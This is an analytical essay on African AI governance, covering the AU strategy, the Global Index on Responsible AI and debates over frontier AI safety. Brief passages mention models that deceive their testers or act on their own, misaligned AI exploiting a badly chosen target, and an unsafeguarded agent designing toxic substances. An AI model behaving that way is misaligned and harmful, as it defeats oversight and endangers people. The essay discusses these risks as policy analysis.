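Most of the section is about disinformation, hate speech, illegal surveillance and the abuse of women online. It then lists threats from generative AI under three headings: the digital sphere (fraud and cyberattacks, for example), political systems and societies, and physical security once AI runs infrastructure or military equipment. A footnote credits the list to an annex to the British government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. The main British paper also discusses humans losing control of AI, but the AU did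 not include that part.

The "Africa-centric" strategy takes its list of threats from London, which is a little awkward. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, a legal analysis of the strategy, Spiniello (2026) asks how the AU can influence global rules when many countries may take part in the talks but a few still control the infrastructure, agendas and concepts. The borrowed list is a small example of that control over concepts. But fraud and faked videos are real problems in Nairobi as well as London, and the AU had no safety institute of its own to write a list.

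The strategy comes closest to describing a catastrophe in its passage on military AI. An AI system wrongly predicts an attack, so one side prepares for war. The other side sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the prediction. The AU wants an expert group to study AI's effects on peace and security, and more African participation in talks on the subject. The strategy also notes that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called in 2021 for humans to keep control over AI. That call concerns who should make decisions and does not address how to control a system that resists.

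The African Union strategy mentions existential risk in one clause, in its chapter on international cooperation. The chapter recommends that the AU Commission "coordinate and lead" Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU does not explain what these risks are, and the actions that follow concern general diplomacy, such as training negotiators and agreeing common positions before big meetings. Still, an AU official who wants to raise the risk of extinction can point to this clause as a mandate.

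Four other promises could bring in frontier safety, depending on how the AU carries them out:

- **Research on long-term risks.** The AU wants fellowships, research chairs and funding for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks to African societies. Extinction would fit this description, but so would the slow loss of a language.
- **An ethics board.** An independent regional board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Taken literally, developers would have to apply before they build. The AU does not say whether the board could refuse, and the companies that build the largest systems are mostly outside its reach.
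- **A safety centre.** An existing institution would become a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. Its task would be to analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure, with no mention of testing frontier models.
- **An annual conference on AI safety and security.** Governments, companies and international organisations would meet to exchange experience and discuss solutions.

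### What the AU had done by December 2026

The AU planned to spend 2025 and 2026 mainly on preparation. According to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, this includes research, public engagement and partnerships to raise money. The AU also meant to create an advisory board and choose its centres of excellence in this period. It will review progress in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028. At the end of 2026, it would therefore be fair to judge the strategy by whether the institutions and money are in place, but not yet by whether farmers or patients are better off.

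According to AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, people from more than 40 African countries, including heads of state, attended a high-level dialogue in 2025 that built on the African Union strategy. The East African Community, a regional bloc, had a draft AI strategy before its ministers in November 2026, Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*.

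National governments, which are mainly responsible for carrying out the strategy, are behind. In 2024 the AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a workshop in Nairobi with senior officials from 12 African governments. It concluded in *AI governance in Africa* that most African countries still had no national strategy and that those with one struggled to put it into effect.

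There is much less evidence of progress on the new institutions. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a May 2026 entry in its policy database, describes the AU's readiness index and 2027 review as planned, and mentions no working ethics board, safety centre or annual conference. This is weak evidence of a lack of progress, because the entry summarises a plan and the AU may have made progress with little publicity. A project similar to the safety centre is under way outside the AU. Adams's organisation and the University of Cape Town have a grant from Canadian and British public funders for an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security.

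In the strategy, the AU and its members promise to invest and to "mobilise financing", but they do not say how much or by when. The most prominent partnership so far is with Google, an American company. The AU Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on 17 February 2026, covering AI, digital and cloud infrastructure, among other things. Such memoranda usually record intentions and do not bind anyone to spend money.

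Someone who shares Adams's view of empire would say this is how dependence starts. The African Union (2026) instead presents the agreement as a way to build Africa's "sovereign digital capacity" and go beyond merely adopting technology. Whether the agreement does this will depend on its terms. Training engineers and letting governments move their data to another supplier would help. Free cloud credit that runs out after a few years would make Africa more dependent.

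### How the Global Index scores governments

The Global Index on Responsible AI is an attempt to measure what governments have actually done. It comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank that Adams founded and runs. The first edition appeared in 2024, and Adams and her colleague Nicolas Grossman launched the second in Geneva in July 2026 (Kuria, 2026, *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026*).

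African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) gives the Center's account of the index's method. The researchers turned international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles, into indicators comparable across countries. They checked this framework with civil-society groups working on digital rights. Then they hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence for every primary indicator, which produced more than 68,000 data points. Each country's score, out of 100, reflects its AI policies and how far it has implemented them, the work of civil society, and enabling conditions.

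Local experts can find things that a researcher in Cape Town or London would miss, but a country's score may then depend partly on one person's diligence and on how much its government publishes. In the Global Index on Responsible AI's *Responsible AI. 2024* (2024), a contributor who had also once created an index praised this one but compared all such methods to "the famous sausage factory".

The index's 2024 edition covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, 41 of them African, according to Cybil Portal's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). Its main finding was that AI was developing far faster than efforts to protect human rights, according to *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* by IDRC, the index's Canadian funder.

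The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, and the average score is about 35. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. Africa has the lowest regional average, 22. Only six African countries score above the world average: Nigeria (45.93), Egypt (41.26), Kenya (39.53), Ghana (38.43), Benin (37.01) and Morocco.

Governments in the Global South have policies on an average of 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. Most of these policies are soft law, such as strategies and guidelines, and 78 per cent are not binding. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of all cases where a framework was active, and in 45 per cent of those in the Global South.

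Within Africa, governments had implemented 66 per cent of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. That fits the AU's priorities, which put development first. Another explanation is that a ministry can start a coding course much more easily than it can set up a regulator.

People in a country with a good score may still be at risk from their government's use of AI. The researchers documented "unacceptable-risk" uses of AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, although Kenya and Ghana have the third and fourth highest scores in Africa. Worldwide, they found credible evidence of government misuse in 35 countries, and only 18 per cent of countries require governments to disclose the AI systems they use. African civil-society groups could press for disclosure, but the researchers found that they mostly raise awareness and build skills, and that fewer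 try to hold governments to account.

### Nigeria's rise

Nigeria ranked first in Africa. Its score rose from 7.21 to 45.93 points and its global rank from 80th to 38th, according to the Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa on Latest Global AI Ranking Index*. In ICIR's *Nigeria tops Africa's AI ranking*, the minister's aide, Isime Esene, credits "deliberate and strategic efforts" by the federal government, including its work on a national AI strategy.

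Some of the rise is surely real. Nigeria's 2025 strategy falls within the period the second edition covers, and the index praises the country for AI literacy and for protecting children. But a comparison of the two editions shows that the method also changed. In November 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025) said that the next edition would have "new thematic dimensions". The figures for 2024 come partly from LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024).

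| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and jurisdictions | 138 | 135 |
| African countries | 41 | 39 |
| Period of the evidence | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Subjects | 19 thematic areas, grouped under human rights, governance and capacities | Public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, trust and safety |
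| What counts towards the score | Government frameworks, government actions, work by non-state groups | AI policy and its implementation, civil-society engagement, enabling conditions |
| Nigeria | 7.21 points, 80th | 45.93 points, 38th |

The two scores therefore don't establish a sixfold improvement. The change in rank is better evidence because the new method applied to every country, but it can also exaggerate progress. If 7.21 points was enough for 80th place in 2024, more than 50 countries scored no higher than that. With so many scores near zero, one new national strategy could move a country past dozens of others.

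Nigeria also scored higher in 2026 than New Zealand, Singapore and China. Governments score well mostly by adopting policies that respect rights and showing that they act on them, so Nigeria's higher score probably doesn't mean that it is better at building AI than China or that Nigerians are better protected from bad algorithms than New Zealanders. *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, from the Nigerian civil-society group Media Rights Agenda, is more measured than the ministry, reporting both the country's first place in Africa and a call for a stronger framework for responsible AI.

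### Adams's two roles

Adams helped write the AU's strategy and now leads the Global Center on AI Governance, whose index scores the governments responsible for carrying the strategy out. The strategy also recommends that the AU use the Center's African Observatory on Responsible AI to support implementation. The Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists the observatory and the index as its two flagship projects, both of which receive Canadian and British public money, and names Google and Meta among the Center's research partners.

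There is no sign that she has scored African governments leniently, since their average score is the lowest of any region, and the index does not score the AU itself. The index is more likely to be biased in what it counts as good governance. UNESCO supported the AU strategy, and its ethics recommendation is one of the main sources for both the strategy and the index. A government that follows the AU's advice and writes a national strategy covering the right topics will therefore tend to gain points, whether or not this was the best use of its few AI specialists. It might help its people more by spending the same effort on reliable electricity, which the AU also says AI needs, but get a lower score.

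The index also does not yet show whether the strategy works. The index's evidence ends in September 2025, nine months into the AU's first phase, and many of the policies it counts would probably have existed without the strategy.

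## Is frontier AI safety an imported agenda?

Frontier models have only a small place in the African Union strategy and the Global Index. Africans who work on AI disagree about whether their governments should worry more about frontier models.

The frontier safety agenda began outside Africa. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by a practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, calls it "a Western conversation" with texts from Oxford and Berkeley. Foreign funders also pay for much of the African work on the subject. But the agenda's concerns could still apply to Africa. The harder questions are how much these dangers threaten Africans, and whether the few people able to work on them have something more urgent to do.

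### How a model can pass its tests and still do harm

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She thinks the AI safety agenda is incomplete rather than mistaken. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she separates model risk, which lies in the system itself, from deployment risk, which lies in how people use it.

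AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, mainly check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, deceive its testers or act dangerously on its own. Orembo calls these concerns "legitimate", but she thinks more ordinary systems already threaten livelihoods where public institutions are weak. Her examples include credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans, digital identity schemes that people cannot refuse and automated welfare decisions with no appeal.

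Suppose a health ministry installs a chatbot in rural clinics. Testers abroad have found that it refuses to help make weapons and does not deceive them. It could still name the wrong drug when a nurse asks a question in a language it handles poorly. Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel found machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

In a country with strong institutions, a pharmacist might notice the mistake, a patient might sue, and a regulator might make the company fix the system. Orembo argues that many safety proposals assume such institutions, along with reliable electricity and a free press. A company's published report on its model's failures helps only where somebody can act on it.

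Weak courts are a problem of government that no AI institute can solve, but an institute could test the chatbot in the nurse's language before the ministry buys it. Orembo is less convincing when she calls deployment harms "existential" because of their "slow violence". Losing access to credit can ruin a family, but it is a different kind of loss from human extinction, and using one word for both makes them harder to compare.

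### A wider meaning of safety

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) keep the word "safety" but apply it broadly, including to jobs, elections, water and electronic waste. They borrow three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. They illustrate these with African cases, such as the accounts OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Loss of control appears in a heading, but the text below it covers drones, mercenaries and extremist groups, not AI that resists its operators.

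Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured, or 11 of 41, showed any concrete activity on "safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the first Global Index, whose evidence predates the AU strategy. A country counted if researchers found a government framework, a government action or work by a non-state group, so one civil-society project could be enough. Only Kenya had all three, and the Kenyan document that Segun and colleagues describe mostly calls for a future plan. The figure shows that few countries had made even a small start, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone was testing frontier models.

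Their plan has five points:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most vulnerable to economic harm.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public about AI through schools, online courses and campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
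5. Hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, which would also negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The early-warning system could be dangerous. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo. Segun and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. Such leaders could use the system to find their critics, and the plan's only protection against this is its general commitment to human rights.

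### Disasters below the threshold

Researchers at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan group that studies AI safety, are closer to the frontier agenda. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that frontier AI could cause sudden, severe harm, and argues that tests designed in rich countries may miss how this could happen in Africa.

They call a risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its annual GDP. The harm must also be one that would not have reached this scale without frontier AI ("amplification") and that comes too fast for ordinary institutions to cope ("suddenness").

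An armed group might use a model to write incitement in six local languages and broadcast it by radio, causing thousands of deaths within weeks. This case would fail on amplification if the group's own writers could have caused the same killing, but would meet both criteria if the model let the group reach many more districts before anyone could respond. A thousand deaths over a decade would not count, even if AI caused them all. Ireri and colleagues would treat those as a social effect of AI that needs other methods. Much of what worries Orembo therefore falls outside their definition.

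Their economic threshold is a percentage because a fixed sum works poorly for small economies. Anthropic and OpenAI have defined catastrophic or severe damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. The table applies different losses to the GDP figures that Ireri and colleagues use.

| | Kenya | United Kingdom | São Tomé and Príncipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | $130 billion | $3.6 trillion | $822 million |
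| A $200 billion loss | 154% of GDP | 5.6% of GDP | 243 times GDP |
| A $10 billion loss | 7.7% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP | 12 times GDP |
| The 5% threshold | $6.5 billion | $180 billion | $41 million |

The $200 billion loss that Ireri and colleagues use as their example is a little artificial, because few disasters could destroy a year and a half of Kenya's output. The $10 billion loss is more realistic. If an AI-assisted cyberattack stopped mobile payments and electricity for weeks and cost Kenya that much, it would be a national catastrophe but far too small to meet the companies' definition. California's law sets its threshold at $1 billion, which is low enough to cover the Kenyan case but still more than São Tomé produces in a year.

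For Britain, the 5 per cent rule gives a figure close to the companies' own. For the United States it would give more than a trillion dollars, which is absurdly high. The sensible reform would be to use the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is lower.

Ireri and colleagues also conclude that there is no specifically African form of misalignment, which is AI's failure to follow human intentions. A model that learns to exploit a badly chosen target will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African languages and conditions may still expose faults that tests elsewhere miss, in which case African testing would protect everyone.

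This is a good answer to the charge that the agenda is imported, but so far it is mostly theoretical, since Ireri and colleagues ran no tests. They do show a real gap between testing and use. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, but only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity.

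In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues had already looked further ahead, to AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people. They fear it could make poor countries poorer, wars deadlier, dictatorships more durable, manipulation easier and Western culture more dominant. They also think misaligned AI could cause mass death, possibly human extinction.

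Their economic argument is the easiest to check. Companies moved call centres and computer services to poorer countries because labour was cheap there, and if AI becomes even cheaper, they can move the work back. The argument about extinction depends little on geography, since extinction would kill everyone.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws would be enough, because people could reach a banned model through a virtual private network and the data centres running it might be abroad. They want governments to form coalitions and press AI companies and Western countries while the technology is still under development. They are vague about what such a coalition could offer or withhold. This is a serious gap, because a company in San Francisco could ignore requests that carry no incentive or penalty.

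### What governments say about risk

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) argues that African governments neglect "structural" risks. These include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democracy, and advanced AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. "Proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, are nearer and easier to regulate.

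The researchers read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the AU. They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the AU. They rated each country's documents for tone and for emphasis on development and on safety. Development rated high everywhere except in Morocco's public statements, where it was medium. Safety ratings varied much more.

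| | Safety in strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
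| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low |

Ethiopia has the widest gap between its strategy and its leaders' public statements. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI.

The sample is small, with about three statements for each government or body. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions when AI was the main subject, and left out some material because of its language. The ratings are their own judgements, and they do not report whether a second reader would have agreed. They did not rate governments outside Africa, so the results cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than others do.

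The main claim, that existing policies give structural risks "no attention at all", also seems too strong. The published ratings combine proximate and structural safety in one score, so the claim rests on the paper's description of the policy documents. But the paper also says that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, which sound like structural risks by the paper's own definition, so "very little attention" would be safer.

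Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, thinks Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks widespread access to electricity. The case for this view is strong. According to Ireri and colleagues, fewer than half of Africans have a power supply that works all or most of the time, and sub-Saharan Africa has about a third of the health workers it needs for universal care. A government that can pay for only one of the two, a power line to a clinic or a study of deceptive AI, should probably build the power line.

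But Elumelu's argument is as much an argument against buying AI as against making it safe. A ministry that has found the money to install a system cannot reasonably say it is too poor to test it. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, so countries cannot put off safety until they are richer.

### Do the two kinds of risk compete?

Some evidence suggests that frontier safety leaves other harms out. *Whose Safety?* (2026) searched AI safety research for work on racism against Black people and found none. This shows a gap, but not that safety work caused it. Much research on racial bias is published as fairness research instead, and we would need evidence of money or researchers moving between the two fields to show that one had displaced the other.

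In Africa, the same people often work on both the broad safety agenda and severe risks. Cecil Abungu and the University of Cape Town academic Jonathan Shock both helped write the broad agenda of Segun and colleagues and the narrower study of severe risks. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) covers biased data and job losses, as well as an experiment in which a researcher named Akogo ran an AI agent without safeguards and it designed toxic substances. This is a model risk that an African researcher chose to study, although a design on a computer is a long way from a weapon.

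The two kinds of risk overlap most in language. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* says that leaving out Hausa is "not a choice between urgent and existential". If a model's safeguards work badly in Hausa, it may give a patient harmful advice and help an attacker it would have refused in English. One set of Hausa tests could check for both problems.

Staff time is harder to share, because a tester in Nairobi who spends a month measuring a model's hacking skills cannot spend that month checking loan apps. Britain's institute already tests hacking skills with far more money, and nobody abroad is likely to check the loan apps. African testers would therefore add most by working on local languages, clinics and infrastructure, including the severe failures that could begin there.

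### Choice or lack of capacity

Governments lack equipment and specialists. Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. Ireri and colleagues put the cost of even second-hand hardware for large open models at $40,000 to $300,000 or more.

Renting access to a model is much cheaper. Ireri and colleagues say that a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, but at their quoted price of $10 per million tokens, the basic bill would be $500. Britain's AI Security Institute also offers free testing software. A ministry could afford a modest programme, though it might struggle to find people to run it.

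Capacity explains even less about what governments write, because a page on loss of control takes few resources to write. Egypt's strategy rated lower for safety than those of Rwanda and Ethiopia, although both countries are much poorer. The ratings are rough, but they suggest that governments choose what to emphasise and then lack the means to do much of what they promise.

Politics probably matters too. Iluobe and Selvan point out that disinformation has identifiable victims and often targets politicians. A minister who has appeared in a deepfake already takes that risk seriously, but may think, with some reason, that nothing an African government does will change how an American company trains its models.

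### Kenya's seat and the missing institute

Kenya helped to found the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 and is its only African member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government, which now coordinates it.

Membership gives Kenya a say in how countries test AI, but Kenya had no institute of its own when it joined. At the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, members completed their first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists three new discussion papers, from Singapore, Canada and France. Like most members, Kenya wrote none of them. The French paper may still be useful to Kenya because it advises testers with few resources to start from the decision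 their results will inform, such as whether a ministry should buy a particular system.

Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership and its scheme for supervising new AI applications, but says Africa needs institutions that produce their own evidence. Safety institutes can examine models before release only because companies have agreed to let them. Kenya may be seeking such access more directly. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports that Kenya agreed in September to cooperate with Anthropic on responsible AI and research. This agreement could be more useful than Kenya's membership if it lets Kenyan testers examine new models early. Researchers elsewhere can already test open models without anyone's permission.

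As of early December 2026, no African government seems to have a working institute that tests frontier models. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened in September 2025, is based at a university and is not a government body. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) describes growing political interest after President William Ruto discussed AI safety with France's Emmanuel Macron. A new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments, according to Njaaga in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

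Eswatini has come closest. On 27 October 2026, its national standards authority and AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence to help Africans assess and certify AI systems. The centre's planned laboratory for testing systems under local conditions was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

Orembo would prefer one regional institute under the AU, because few of Africa's 54 countries could staff their own. A shared institute could hire enough specialists to be useful, and companies would find it harder to ignore than a single small country. But it would still depend on national regulators to act on its findings. For example, if it found that a clinic chatbot confused two drugs in Hausa, Nigerian regulators would have to remove it from clinics.
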